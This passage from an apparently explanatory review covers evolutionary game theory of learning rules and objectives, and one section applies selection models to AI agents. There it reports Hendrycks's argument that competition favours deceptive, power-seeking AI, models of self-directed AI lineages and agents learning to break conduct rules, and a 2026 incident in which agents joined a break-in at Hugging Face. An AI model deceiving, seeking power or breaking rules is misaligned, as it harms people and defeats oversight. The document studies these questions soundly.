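With b = 2 and c = 1, a selfish partner learns to cooperate for its own benefit once the team learner is more than 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate after the partner cooperates than after the partner defects. Two selfish learners that start from defection never learn to cooperate, because the first to do so would be worse off.

### From 20 learning steps to 60

McAvoy and colleagues then put both rules into a large population without a graph and applied the replicator equation to each rule's payoff after n learning steps.

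| Learning steps before comparison | Which rule spreads |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 20 | Selfish learning, from any mixture |
| About 20 to 60 | Either, depending on which is common enough |
| More than about 60 | Team learning, from any mixture |

At short horizons, two team learners already earn more than two selfish learners, but a selfish learner earns more than a team learner against either kind of partner. At long horizons, team learning takes over even if only 0.1% of the population uses it at the start.

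In every game that McAvoy and colleagues studied, a team learner's selfish partner earns at least as much as the team learner. But selection depends on each rule's average across the population. When team learners are rare, they nearly always have selfish partners and eventually earn close to 1 per round. Selfish learners mostly meet each other, and few of those pairs cooperate, so selfish learners average roughly 0.1, even though the few with team-learning partners do very well.

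The contest favours team learning because McAvoy and colleagues chose σ separately for each game, usually by testing 100 values and keeping the one that earned a team learner the most against a selfish partner. However, they report that a single value of 0.25 gives similar results in all their main examples. The contest also includes only two learning rules, so it doesn't test team learning against a rule that exploits it.

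### Games in which selfish learning survives

Even two team learners can get stuck on the worse outcome in a stag hunt. With the payoffs used earlier, two hare hunters earn 3 each. If one switches to stag, their total falls from 6 to 3 and their payoffs become unequal, so the switch serves neither objective. But pairs of team learners get stuck less often than selfish pairs, and team learning still takes over at long horizons.

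Selfish learning can survive at long horizons when it already produces the highest average payoff. Suppose two players do best by choosing different actions, which gives one of them 3 and the other 2. Two selfish learners settle into fixed roles and average 2.5, while two team learners take turns and earn 2.5 each, so sharing the payoff equally gives team learners no advantage. McAvoy and colleagues found that selfish learning could survive in the hero game, which has this structure, and in snowdrift games where taking turns yields a higher payoff than mutual cooperation.

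### What a graph does to the horizon

Ohtsuki and Nowak derived a version of the replicator equation for regular graphs under weak selection, and McAvoy and colleagues applied it to the two rules. Write a_FS for what a team learner earns against a selfish learner, a_SF for what the selfish learner earns in that pair, and a_FF and a_SS for the payoffs in uniform pairs. Under death–birth updating with degree k, the graph adds

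[(k + 1)(a_FF − a_SS) + a_FS − a_SF] / [(k + 1)(k − 2)]

to a_FS and subtracts the same amount from a_SF.

Suppose that after a short period of learning, two team learners earn 0.6 each, two selfish learners earn 0.2 each, and in a mixed pair the team learner earns 0.1 and the selfish learner 0.7. Without a graph, selfish learning is better by 0.1 against either partner. With four neighbours per agent, the correction is 0.14, which makes team learning better by 0.04 against either partner. With ten neighbours, the correction is only 0.04, so selfish learning is still better.

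On a graph where each agent has few neighbours, team learning may therefore take over at a shorter horizon. The gain comes from assortment, as it does for cooperators under the same update rule. However, the calculation uses payoffs from isolated pairs, which in effect lets an agent learn a separate strategy for each neighbour. An agent that had to use the same strategy with all its neighbours would probably have less influence over each.

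### Human players and unequal rewards

McAvoy and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which German biology students played 60 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against a computer program. The students did not know what their opponent was. In each round, both players earned 30 cents if they both cooperated and 10 cents if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 cents and the cooperator earned nothing.

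Full cooperation was the student's most profitable choice against both a "strongly generous" program and a "strongly extortionate" one. Against the generous program, a student who always cooperated earned 30 cents a round, as did the program. The extortionate program cooperated just often enough for such a student to earn about 19 cents a round, while it earned 37 cents. A selfish learner should therefore come to cooperate with both programs, while a team learner should hold back against the extortionate one, because cooperating widens the gap between the program's earnings and its own.

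Students cooperated 31% of the time in the first three rounds against either program. By the last three rounds, they cooperated 85% of the time against the generous program but only 33% against the extortionate one. With milder versions of the programs, cooperation over all rounds averaged 65% against the generous one and 40% against the extortionate one, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.063).

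The two strong treatments had only 28 participants between them, and the programs differed in other ways, such as whether they opened with cooperation. McAvoy and colleagues also cite the finding that the difference disappeared when participants knew they faced a computer, which supports fairness as the explanation. This is evidence that people care about unequal payoffs in such games, but it doesn't test whether selection produced that concern.

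### Selfish learners who learn at different speeds

Selfish learning fails in fixed pairs, but not always in groups. Wolfe and Plotkin cite another study, led by McAvoy, in which selfish learners in a large population, who rarely met the same individual twice, could reach cooperation. In Wolfe and Plotkin's own model, cooperation arises in a different way.

The simulation had 2,500 agents playing a repeated donation game with b = 1 and c = 0.5. An agent's strategy consists of the probability that it cooperates after its partner cooperated (its reciprocity) and after its partner defected (its forgiveness). At every step, each agent plays everyone and then moves its strategy in the direction that most quickly raises its own average payoff. Its learning rate sets how far the strategy moves.

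When all agents had a learning rate of 0.2, the population ended in unconditional defection. When the rates were spread evenly between 0.01 and 0.39, with the same average, the population approached generous tit-for-tat. Agents then almost always answered cooperation with cooperation and forgave about half of all defections, which gave them nearly the highest payoff the group could achieve.

The condition r > c/b explains the difference. In a random starting population, most partners are not responsive enough for cooperation to be worthwhile, so all agents begin to forgive less and, at first, reciprocate less. Fast learners soon become defectors. Against defectors, an agent gains a lot by forgiving less but almost nothing by reciprocating less, because there is little cooperation to reciprocate. Slow learners who started with high reciprocity therefore keep most of it until forgiveness reaches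 its minimum. If enough of them remain, other agents benefit from reciprocating more, and later from forgiving more. When all agents learn at the same rate, too little high reciprocity survives for this to happen.

Variable learning rates also helped populations recover from disturbances. Wolfe and Plotkin disturbed populations that had reached generous tit-for-tat, running 500 simulations with varied rates and 500 with a uniform rate. All agents returned to high reciprocity in every simulation with varied rates, but none did in any simulation with a uniform rate. A population with a uniform rate and small random errors in learning also came close to generous tit-for-tat, so such errors can replace varied rates in reaching that strategy.

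A learner can also take its partner's learning into account directly. In *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning*, Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame (2024) simulated 200,000 learners who met a new random partner at every step. Learners who allowed for their partner's next adjustment promoted cooperation in the stag hunt, compared with learners who followed only their own payoff. Agents with more successful learning rules do not multiply in this model or in Wolfe and Plotkin's. Slow learners keep cooperation possible for everyone in Wolfe and Plotkin's population, but selection would preserve them only if they earned at least as much as fast learners.

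### When noisy learning pays

*Evolution of noisy learning in games* (Couto, Santos and Hilbe, 2026) models selection on how strongly learners respond to payoffs. At each step, one of two players compares its current payoff with what its other action would have earned, and chooses between the two actions by the Boltzmann rule. Its sensitivity to payoffs, β, is the inverse of the exploration rate T, so a higher β means less noise. Each player keeps the same β while it learns. Selection then compares payoffs averaged over the whole learning process, so success is counted over a long time. Offspring inherit β with small random changes.

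Selection removes noise in most prisoner's dilemmas, as one would expect. In the donation game, a learner's choices don't affect how often its partner cooperates, so the learner more sensitive to payoffs, which cooperates less, always has the advantage. But everyone earns less as this sensitivity, β, rises. With b = 2 and c = 1, the average payoff is 0.5 at β = 0, 0.27 at β = 1 and less than 0.01 at β = 5.

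Noise can help in the snowdrift game. In one of Couto and colleagues' examples, two cooperators earn 1 each, two defectors earn nothing, and when a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns 1.5 and the cooperator 0.1. The table gives the average payoffs under their model for two values of β.

| Learner | Against β = 2 | Against β = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| β = 2 (noisy) | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| β = 16 (sensitive) | 0.63 | 0.73 |

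A noisy learner in the bad role earns 0.1, so it loses little by defecting and often does so. A sensitive partner responds to mutual defection by cooperating, which gives the noisy learner the good role. The noisy learner leaves that role less often because it has more to lose, 0.5 instead of 0.1. Being noisy is therefore an advantage when most learners are sensitive, though only a small one here. Selection in this game stops at β of about 5.6, where neither noisier nor more sensitive learners can spread.

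In some stag hunts where hare is risk-dominant, the population splits into players who choose almost at random and players who respond closely to their partners. The random choosers sometimes hunt stag and their partners follow, so average payoffs eventually rise. Couto and colleagues also found games with a finite best sensitivity under four other learning rules. They studied only well-mixed populations and left networks to future work.

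*Evolutionary Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Group Social Dilemmas* (Mintz and Fu, 2024) combines Q-learning with birth and death. In each round, every agent dies with a small fixed probability, and the offspring of another agent replaces it. Agents with a higher average payoff are more likely to be the parent. The death rate sets the selection horizon. For example, an agent that dies with probability 0.01 per round learns for 100 rounds on average.

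The agents play a public goods game in which each contributor pays 1 and every member receives an amount that depends on the number of contributors. Learning could go wrong even without births or deaths. In groups of five, each contribution gave every member 0.9, so an agent always earned 0.1 less by contributing than by defecting. At T = 0.5, agents with accurate estimates would contribute 45% of the time, but after 500 rounds those with a high learning rate and little concern for future rewards contributed about 85% of the time. They had probably hardly tried defecting. If everyone contributes, each earns 3.5, and an agent that keeps contributing never learns that defecting would bring 3.6.

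When Mintz and Fu let selection act on the exploration rate, it rose in some games, fell in others and settled at an intermediate value in still others. In groups of three, if the reward with three contributors was above 3, exploration rose once the reward with two contributors passed a threshold, while for smaller rewards it mostly fell. This pattern is a conjecture, based on a calculation that replaces each action's reward with its average over all possible groups. Their simulations of finite populations generally agreed with it, but they ran only a few because computing time was limited.

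### Growth over many generations

All these models rank learning rules by average payoff. The average is a poor guide when every copy of a rule faces the same risk at the same time and success multiplies from one generation to the next.

Suppose that in each generation the environment rewards action A with probability 0.75 and action B otherwise. A copy that took the rewarded action leaves two copies and the others leave none. Let f be the share of a large lineage that chooses A. The lineage grows by a factor of 2f when the environment rewards A and 2(1 − f) when it rewards B. Growth multiplies, so the long-run rate is the average of the logarithms:

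g = 0.75 ln(2f) + 0.25 ln[2(1 − f)].

The rate is highest where 0.75/f = 0.25/(1 − f), which gives f = 0.75. At that point g is 0.131, or about 14% growth per generation.

| Share choosing A | Mean copies per agent | Long-run growth per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0% |
| 75% | 1.25 | 14% |
| 90% | 1.40 | 4% |
| 95% | 1.45 | −9% |
| 100% | 1.50 | Extinction |

A lineage that always chooses A has the highest mean size, but it dies out the first time the environment rewards B, after four generations on average. The mean is high because a few lucky lineages grow very large. After ten generations, only 6% of such lineages still exist, each at 1,024 times its original size.

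Which behaviour looks better again depends on the time horizon. A lineage that always chooses A is ahead of the mixed one until B comes up. The probability that B has not yet come up is 75% after one generation, 42% after three and 6% after ten. For an individual copy, mixing is suboptimal at any horizon, because a copy in the mixed lineage takes the rewarded action 62.5% of the time, compared with 75% for a copy that always chooses A.

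Thomas Brennan and Andrew Lo developed this model in 2011. It has the same mathematics as Kelly's rule for gamblers, who maximise long-run growth by dividing their stakes in proportion to the probabilities. The result depends on all copies sharing the same draw. If each copy faced an independent draw, a large lineage that always chose A would grow by 50% every generation. If the draw were shared in half of all generations and separate in the rest, the best share of copies choosing A would be about 85%.

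### Lineages of AI agents

*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) applies the model to copies of an AI agent that must choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. Developers and users keep the copies whose choice they reward and discard the others. A test environment that rewards only task completion favours agents that always complete the task. If people sometimes reward following the rule instead, a lineage that always completes the task disappears the first time that happens. The fastest-growing lineage then follows the rule as often as people reward following it, so it also sometimes breaks the rule if people sometimes reward that.

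No designer knows these frequencies in advance, so Brennan and colleagues study an agent that learns them by counting. After n cases of a certain kind, in k of which people rewarded completing the task, the agent completes the task with probability (1 + k)/(2 + n) and otherwise follows the rule. If people rewarded following the rule in all of the first 100 cases, the agent breaks it about 1% of the time. If it then trains in an environment that rewards only the task, it breaks the rule about 10% of the time after ten more cases and half of the time after 100.

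In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) ask when selection favours "aligned" AI agents, meaning those that help people even though this slows their own multiplication. In their model, all copies of a lineage occasionally fail together, for example because they share faulty software, and people then restore some of them. Helping people slows a copy's multiplication in normal times but can protect it after a failure, so a lineage may grow fastest by mixing helpful and self-directed behaviour.

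This works only if people direct their help at aligned agents. Let s be the probability that people restore an aligned copy, with 1 − s the probability for a self-directed one. Suppose failures occur in 2% of generations and helping takes 10% of a copy's resources. If people reward aligned copies only through restoration, and copies can't restore themselves, the formula of Lo and Zhao gives these shares of aligned behaviour:

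| People restore aligned copies | People restore self-directed copies | Aligned share with the fastest growth |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 20% |
| 95% | 5% | 15% |
| 90% | 10% | 8% |
| 85% | 15% | 0% |

When people restore aligned and self-directed copies equally, selection favours no alignment, however much the lineage depends on people. Aligned agents may make the human population larger and better able to support AI, but self-directed lineages benefit just as much without the disadvantage of being aligned. Alignment also disappears if copies can restore themselves well enough. In this example, about a fifth of the capacity that people provide is enough, even if people target aligned copies perfectly. Rewards in normal times can support full alignment if the extra reward for aligned copies at least offsets their disadvantage.

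The targeting may not last, because checking which agents are helpful takes effort, and when everyone shares the benefits, people who skip the checking do better than those who do it. Lo and Zhao also find that the share of aligned agents that gives the fastest growth can be too small to prevent human decline.

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks made the less conditional argument that competition between companies and between militaries will favour AI agents that deceive people and gain power. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich objected that this process is more like domestication than natural selection in the wild. Breeders choose which animals reproduce and have often chosen docile ones. Developers could likewise choose obedient systems. Boudry and Friederich agreed with Hendrycks that AI systems that reproduced without human supervision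 could be dangerous.

Lo and Zhao's thresholds make this disagreement more precise. Accurate targeting corresponds to domestication, and self-restoration to the loss of it. But these are models with assumed failure rates, costs and restoration probabilities, and the experiments of Brennan and colleagues use small neural networks. Neither paper reports observations of selection among real AI systems. Both mention a 2026 incident in which about 700 of OpenAI's agents, during a test of their hacking abilities, took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Brennan and colleagues point out that the investigators' observations don't establish how the agents acquired this behaviour.

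## How local reproduction selects for mis-specified objectives

An objective that lowers its holder's payoff can still spread if the agents that hold it mostly meet each other. Reproduction on a graph can cause this because offspring inherit their parent's objective and settle nearby, so agents with the same objective become neighbours even if they can't recognise or choose each other. Whether the objective then survives depends on which agents its holders' offspring compete with.

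### Friendly agents on a lattice

Grund, Waloszek and Helbing (2013), in *How Natural Selection Can Create Both Self- and Other-Regarding Preferences*, simulated agents that differ in how much weight they give their neighbours' payoffs. The 540 agents filled 60% of the sites on a 30 × 30 lattice with wrap-around borders. Each agent played with everyone on the eight surrounding sites, an average of 4.8 neighbours.

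In each period, an agent either cooperated with all its neighbours or defected on all of them. Two cooperators earned R = 1 each and two defectors earned P = 0. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector earned T = 1.1 and the cooperator S = −1. (T is a payoff here, not the exploration rate.)

Each agent has a friendliness ρ between 0 and 1, and its internal objective is

U = (1 − ρ) × own payoff + ρ × average payoff of its neighbours.

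An agent with ρ = 0 is selfish, and any higher value makes the objective mis-specified. Each agent chooses the action that would have best served its objective against its neighbours' last actions. When Grund and colleagues calculate this choice, they count a neighbour's earnings only from its game with the agent.

Each agent dies with probability 0.05 per period, so a generation lasts 20 periods. For each death, one survivor becomes a parent, with a probability proportional to its own payoff, whatever its objective. (Grund and colleagues shift payoffs so that an agent exploited by eight neighbours has zero fitness, which here means adding 8.) The offspring takes the empty site closest to its parent and inherits the parent's friendliness, except that 5% of offspring mutate. A mutant's friendliness is drawn at random from below its parent's value with probability 0.8 and from above it with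 probability 0.2.

Grund and colleagues chose this rule so that mutation would work against friendliness, but it does so only when the parent's friendliness, ρ, is above 0.2. The average mutant has a friendliness of 0.1 + 0.5ρ, which is higher than its parent's if ρ is below 0.2. Since every run starts with selfish defectors, mutation alone would raise the average from 0 towards 0.2.

### Two thresholds for cooperation

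Against a cooperator, cooperating gives both partners 1, so the objective is worth 1. Defecting gives the agent 1.1 and its partner −1, which is worth 1.1 − 2.1ρ. Cooperating is therefore better if

ρ > (T − R)/(T − S) = 0.1/2.1, or about 0.05.

Against a defector, defecting is worth 0 and cooperating is worth 2.1ρ − 1, so cooperating is better if

ρ > (P − S)/(T − S) = 1/2.1, or about 0.48.

Agents above the higher threshold, whom Grund and colleagues call idealists, cooperate whatever their neighbours do. Agents between the thresholds cooperate only if the share of their neighbours who cooperate is at least (1 − 2.1ρ)/0.9.

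| Friendliness ρ | Share of neighbours that must cooperate | Number out of five |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never cooperates | – |
| 0.1 | 88% | 5 |
| 0.2 | 64% | 4 |
| 0.3 | 41% | 3 |
| 0.4 | 18% | 1 |
| 0.5 | None | 0 |

### Why the change is sudden

While everyone defects, an agent with a friendliness of 0.3 behaves exactly like a selfish one and earns the same. Selection can't remove it, so mutation can fill the population with potential cooperators. An idealist with five defecting neighbours has a fitness of 3, compared with 8 for a defector among defectors, and will probably die without offspring. But in the selfish starting population, the mutation rule produces a new idealist about every seven periods.

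Eventually a cooperator is born among agents that are already fairly friendly. A neighbour with ρ = 0.4 needs only one cooperator out of five, so it begins to cooperate in the next period. Agents that border both may follow, and then less friendly agents. The cascade changes behaviour within a few periods, before any agent's objective has changed.

Selection then favours the agents involved. A cooperator with five cooperating neighbours earns 5 and has a fitness of 13. If 20 agents were in this position and the other 520 earned nothing, the 20 would together have about 1.6 offspring and one death per period, so their number would double in little more than a generation. This fits the simulations, in which friendliness stayed low for some time and then rose within a few generations.

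A selfish agent inside such a cluster has a fitness of 13.5, slightly higher than its neighbours'. Its advantage doesn't last, because its selfish offspring settle beside it and defect against it. Some of its friendlier neighbours may also stop cooperating once too many defectors surround them.

Friendliness did not spread when offspring settled on random empty sites instead. An idealist's offspring then mostly land among defectors, and a selfish agent's offspring meet relatives no more often than they meet anyone else. Grund and colleagues varied the share of offspring that settle locally and averaged 100 runs per setting. Friendliness appeared abruptly once this share was high enough, even with T at about 1.3.

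The speed of the change also depends on the payoffs. In this game, cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by 0.1 against a cooperator and by 1 against a defector, so agents across a wide range of friendliness cooperate conditionally. In the donation game, cooperating always lowers the agent's payoff by c and raises its partner's by b. Both thresholds then equal c/(b + c), so no agent cooperates conditionally and no cascade can start. Friendliness could spread only through idealists who happened to be born close together.

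### Distant deaths and empty sites

The rule for choosing parents matters more in this model than *Economics 2.0* (2013) suggests. The paper holds that none of the model's rules favours friendliness or cooperation on its own, so the result must come from their interaction. But a death anywhere on the lattice gives every survivor a chance to reproduce, so a successful cluster grows mostly through the deaths of distant agents. Under death–birth updating, it could grow only when an agent at its border died, however much its members earned.

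Empty sites make this combination possible. On a full lattice, the only free site would be the dead agent's, usually far from the parent. With 40% of sites empty, an offspring can settle beside its parent without displacing a relative. Agents in the cluster also gain neighbours as the gaps fill. A cooperator with eight cooperating neighbours has a fitness of 16, while a defector among defectors has a fitness of 8 at any density.

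The model therefore combines local help with competition across the whole population. This is about as favourable to friendliness as a structured population can be, because it avoids most of the local competition that cancels the advantage of clustering in Taylor's model of altruism.

In Grund and colleagues' work, the friendly agents' neighbours are largely their relatives. The agents' objective therefore spreads by kin selection, in which a trait spreads because it benefits relatives, although Grund and colleagues present their work as an alternative to that explanation. It counts as kin selection under the standard definition, used in *Evolution of preferences in structured populations* (Alger, Weibull and Lehmann, 2020), which doesn't require relatives to recognise each other.

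Grund and colleagues also point out that their populations end up with a wide range of friendliness, similar to the range that surveys find in people. This is weak support, since a mutation rule that redraws friendliness at random would produce a wide range under many kinds of selection.

### Homo moralis

The simulations show that friendliness can evolve, but they don't determine how much of it selection favours in general. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, answered this for pairs of agents who can't see each other's objectives. They allowed every continuous objective to compete and found that one family stands out:

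u(x, y) = (1 − κ) π(x, y) + κ π(x, x).

Here π(x, y) is the agent's material payoff when it plays x and its partner plays y. The second term is the payoff the agent would get if its partner also played x. Alger and Weibull call an agent with this objective Homo moralis. The weight κ is its degree of morality. When κ = 0 the agent is selfish, and when κ = 1 it plays the strategy that would be best if everyone played it.

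In the donation game, an agent that cooperates with probability x, and whose partner cooperates with probability y, earns by − cx on average. If both cooperated with probability x, it would earn (b − c)x. Its objective is therefore

(1 − κ)(by − cx) + κ(b − c)x = (1 − κ)by + (κb − c)x.

The agent can't affect the first term. The second rises with x if

κb > c,

so the agent always cooperates when this holds and always defects when κb is below c. With b = 5 and c = 1, it cooperates if κ is above 0.2.

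The degree of morality that selection favours equals the assortativity of matching, σ, which is the probability that a very rare type meets its own type. For siblings who inherit an objective from their parents, σ is one half. A rare newcomer that plays z in a population that plays x earns

(1 − σ) π(z, x) + σ π(z, z)

on average. Homo moralis with κ = σ maximises exactly this expression, so the residents already play the strategy that would be best for a newcomer. A newcomer can at most match their payoff, and it earns less if it plays something else. (The theorem assumes that the residents have a single best reply to their own strategy.)

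Selfish agents lack this protection. In a population of selfish defectors, everyone earns 0, while a rare agent that always cooperates earns σb − c. If σb exceeds c, this agent can invade without being recognised or changing anyone's behaviour. When matching is random, σ is zero and selfishness is stable, consistent with the earlier results on hidden types.

Positive assortment doesn't always remove selfishness, however. In one of Alger and Weibull's examples, each player gets 5 from mutual cooperation and 3 from mutual defection, while a defector gets 7 against a cooperator, who gets 2. When κ is between 1/4 and 2/3, Homo moralis cooperates with probability (4κ − 1)/(1 + κ), which is 2/3 at κ = 1/2. It always cooperates from κ = 2/3 upward. If σ is below 1/4, it defects as a selfish agent does, so selection can't separate them.

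### Morality compared with altruism

The friendly agents of Grund and colleagues are altruists, because they value what their neighbours actually earn. An altruist that adds α times its partner's payoff to its own cooperates in the donation game if αb > c. This is the same condition as for Homo moralis with κ = α. (A friendliness of ρ corresponds to α = ρ/(1 − ρ), so ρ = 1/3 means α = 1/2.)

Alger (2023) explains in *Evolutionarily stable preferences* that the two objectives can lead to different behaviour in a stag hunt. With the payoffs used earlier (4 each for two stag hunters, 3 for hunting hare and 0 for hunting stag alone), Homo moralis hunts stag even in a population of hare hunters if κ exceeds three quarters. An altruist in that population never does, because switching to stag would reduce its own payoff from 3 to 0 and leave its partner's at 3.

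Altruists can also get stuck in an equilibrium that Homo moralis doesn't have. If α = 1/2 and everyone hunts stag half of the time, altruists are indifferent between the two actions and earn 2.5 each on average. If assortativity is also 1/2, a rare type that always hunts stag meets its own type half of the time and earns 4, and otherwise earns 2 on average. Its overall average is 3, which is more than the altruists earn, so it can invade. According to Alger, Homo moralis is more robust in this sense because its objective follows what a rare type would earn.

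### When neighbours are also competitors

Homo moralis was derived for an abstract matching process, in which individuals can meet relatives without competing with them. Alger, Weibull and Lehmann replaced that process with the island model, a standard model in population biology. Infinitely many groups each contain n adults, who interact only within their group and can't see each other's objectives. Each offspring moves to another group with probability m and otherwise competes for a place in the group where it was born.

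Two quantities now matter. Relatedness, r, is the average share of a rare type's neighbours who descend from the same first carrier of the type. The coefficient of fitness interdependence, λ, measures local competition. It states how much an agent's fitness falls when its neighbours' payoffs rise, relative to how much it rises with the agent's own payoff. For groups of two, the weight on the moral term is

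κ = (r − λ)/(1 − λr).

Helping a relative brings a benefit in proportion to r, but it also strengthens a competitor, which subtracts λ. The denominator reflects a smaller effect. An agent that loses something by helping becomes a weaker competitor, which benefits its related neighbour.

The table applies Alger and colleagues' formulas to groups of two in which 10% of offspring leave, or 10% of learners look outside their group.

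| How objectives pass on | Relatedness r | Local competition λ | Weight κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| By birth, all adults die each period | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0 |
| By birth, 80% of adults survive each period | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| By birth, all adults die, 40% risk of war between groups | 0.68 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| By copying successful adults | 0.68 | 0.82 | −0.31 |

In the first row, 90% of offspring stay at home and neighbours are closely related, yet selection favours agents that maximise their own material payoff. This is Taylor's cancellation applied to objectives instead of behaviour. Local reproduction alone is therefore not enough to select for concern about others.

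Survival raises relatedness without raising competition, because parents live alongside their grown offspring. In the donation game, agents then cooperate if b/c exceeds 3.75. War acts through λ, since a neighbour's payoff now also helps the whole group win. The row for war assumes weak selection, and that a group's chance of winning depends on its members' total payoff. In Alger and colleagues' war model, κ doesn't depend on group size.

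The version in the last row produces spite, meaning that agents give up some of their own payoff to reduce a neighbour's. With κ = −0.31, an agent would give up as much as 0.31 of its own payoff to lower its neighbour's by 1. Each child either keeps its parent's objective out of loyalty or compares adults and adopts the objective of an attractive one, and higher payoffs make an adult more attractive. The table assumes no loyalty. Children who look for a role model at home compare only the local adults, so an agent that makes its neighbour less attractive gets more of them to adopt its own objective. When objectives pass on by birth, offspring from other groups also compete for local places, so an agent gains less from harming a neighbour.

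Spite is weaker in larger groups and when more children are loyal, meaning that they keep their parent's objective. In groups of five, κ is −0.10 when no children are loyal and −0.02 when 80% are.

### From islands to graphs

The result for copying is compatible with the rule b/c > k on regular graphs because agents face different competitors in the two settings. On an island, an agent competes for followers with the same agents it helps, whereas under death–birth updating on a regular graph, it competes mainly with agents two steps away.

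If selection acts on objectives on a graph as it does on islands, the thresholds for cooperative behaviour also determine the weight κ that selection favours, at least in the donation game with hidden objectives and weak selection. An agent cooperates if κb > c, so the favoured κ is the reciprocal of the ratio b/c at which selection starts to favour cooperation. With 100 agents and death–birth updating, κ is 0.49 on a ring, 0.23 at degree 4 and 0.08 at degree 10. It reaches zero at degree 50 and is about −0.01 on the complete graph. Under birth–death updating on the same ring, Grafen's formulas also imply a κ of about −0.01.

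For graphs, the answer from these numbers depends on the update rule. A graph where each agent has few neighbours can select for concern about others when only material payoff counts, but changing the update rule can remove the effect on the same graph. The conversion also leaves out the conditional cooperators of Grund and colleagues, who adjust their behaviour to that of their neighbours.

### Objectives that neighbours can see

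Agents who remain neighbours for a long time may learn each other's preferences. The commitment effects described earlier then add to those of assortment. Alger reports that, for altruists in pairs with relatedness r, the stable α is above r if higher effort by one partner makes effort more worthwhile for the other. If it makes effort less worthwhile, the stable α is below r and can be negative. In the donation game, a partner's action doesn't change how much a player loses by cooperating, so α equals r whether or not agents know each other's preferences.

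Spite can then be advantageous even without relatedness, for the same reason that overproduction benefits the committed firm in the duopoly. In Alger's example, two agents share a fishery, and one that puts in effort x earns (10 − y/2)x − x² when its partner puts in y. Two selfish agents earn 16 each. An agent that subtracts half of its partner's payoff from its own earns 16.02 against a selfish partner, so spite can invade, although two spiteful agents earn only 14.8 each. This kind of spite requires recognition, unlike the kind that arises on islands.

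Erol Akçay and colleagues (2009) studied the opposite case in *A theory for the evolution of other-regard integrating proximate and ultimate perspectives*. As Alger summarises their example, an agent that contributes x while its partner contributes y earns √y − x², so a selfish agent contributes nothing. The agent's objective is its own payoff multiplied by its partner's payoff raised to the power β. Because the payoffs are multiplied, an agent with a positive β contributes more when its partner does.

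The first-order condition for stability gives a β of about 0.32. Each agent then contributes 0.19 and earns 0.40, compared with 0 for two selfish agents and 0.47 at the best common contribution. An agent benefits from contributing slightly more because its partner's contribution then rises by about a third as much. This population has no structure, so the concern for others comes entirely from the partner's response.

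### Selected and assigned objectives

Many spatial models include agents that care about others without testing whether selection would produce them. In *Selfishness, fraternity, and other-regarding preference in spatial evolutionary games*, György Szabó and Attila Szolnoki (2012) gave all players on a square lattice the same fixed weight on their partners' income. When players valued their partners' income as much as their own and made few errors, they settled into the arrangement with the highest total payoff. This shows what such an objective does once everyone has it, but a selfish newcomer might still earn more than the rest.

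*The Co-Evolution of Fairness Preferences and Costly Punishment* likewise gives every agent in a simulation the same type of preference and lets only the level of cooperation and the propensity to punish evolve. The aim is to find which preference leads to as much punishment as people show in experiments. In *An Evolutionary Model of Cooperation, Fairness and Altruistic Punishment*, agents with different preferences compete, and those that dislike earning less than others always displace purely selfish ones if the simulation runs long enough.

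In other models, selection acts on behaviours, though these are named after motives. *Altruists, Egoists, and Hooligans in a Local Interaction Model* (Ilan Eshel, Larry Samuelson and Avner Shaked, 1998) places altruists and egoists on a ring. An altruist gives 1 to each of its two neighbours at a total cost of C. Each agent compares the average payoffs of the altruists and egoists among itself and its neighbours, and copies the type with the higher average.

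At the border between two long blocks, the last altruist sees altruists earning 1.5 − C on average and an egoist earning 1. The first egoist sees an altruist earning 1 − C and egoists earning 0.5 on average. Both choose altruism if C is below one half. In the donation game, this condition becomes b/c > 4, the same threshold Ohtsuki and Nowak later found for imitation on a large ring. But these altruists don't maximise anything, so concern for neighbours and a fixed habit of helping them are indistinguishable in the model.

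*Competition between self- and other-regarding preferences in resolving social dilemmas* (2024) models direct competition between selfish and other-regarding objectives. Players interact in groups and decide whether to change their behaviour by looking either at their own income or only at the income of others. Cooperation can be more productive under one objective than under the other. Other-regarding players could take over even when selfish cooperation was more productive. When selfish cooperation had only a small productivity advantage, selfish cooperators, selfish defectors and other-regarding cooperators all survived together. Selfish cooperators displaced other-regarding cooperators in direct contact, but many selfish players were defectors, and other-regarding cooperators advanced against them.

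## Evolved and designed rewards in multi-agent reinforcement learning

Most models of evolving objectives assume that an agent can work out which action best serves its objective. A reinforcement learner has to discover this by trial and error in a limited lifetime, and some consequences come too late, or are too deadly, for it to learn from them. A reward that differs from material payoff can make up for these limits, so selection may favour one even when an agent has no partner to influence and no relatives to help.

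### Why the best reward can differ from fitness

David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated learning and evolution together in *Interactions between Learning and Evolution* (1991). Each creature inherited a neural network that rated its situation as good or bad. Another network chose its actions and learned during its life to raise those ratings. Populations that both evolved and learned lasted longer than populations that did only one.

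Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto made the idea precise in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009). Let F(h) be the fitness that results from a life history h. The optimal reward for a given learner is

R* = argmax_R E[F(h) | R],

the reward R that leads this learner to the highest expected fitness across the environments it may face. Fitness itself can be one of the candidates, so the optimal reward never does worse than fitness. It does better if the learner has a weakness that another reward can correct.

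Suppose a prey animal meets a predator 20 times in its life. If it runs, it gains nothing. If it stays, it eats one extra unit of food but has a 10% chance of dying. After each encounter it survives, it finds five units of food elsewhere. Total food eaten stands for fitness.

An animal whose only reward is food learns to stay near a predator rather than run, because every time it has stayed and survived, it has got more food than by running. The table compares this animal with one that also gets a reward of −2 for staying, ignoring the few trials each needs to learn.

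| Reward | What the animal learns | Chance of surviving all 20 encounters | Expected food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food only | To stay | 12% | 47 |
| Food, and −2 for staying near a predator | To run | 100% | 100 |

This objective is mis-specified because the penalty corresponds to no material loss, yet the penalty more than doubles the animal's fitness. An animal that knew the risk from birth would run from all but the last predator even without the penalty.

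### Cleanup and Harvest

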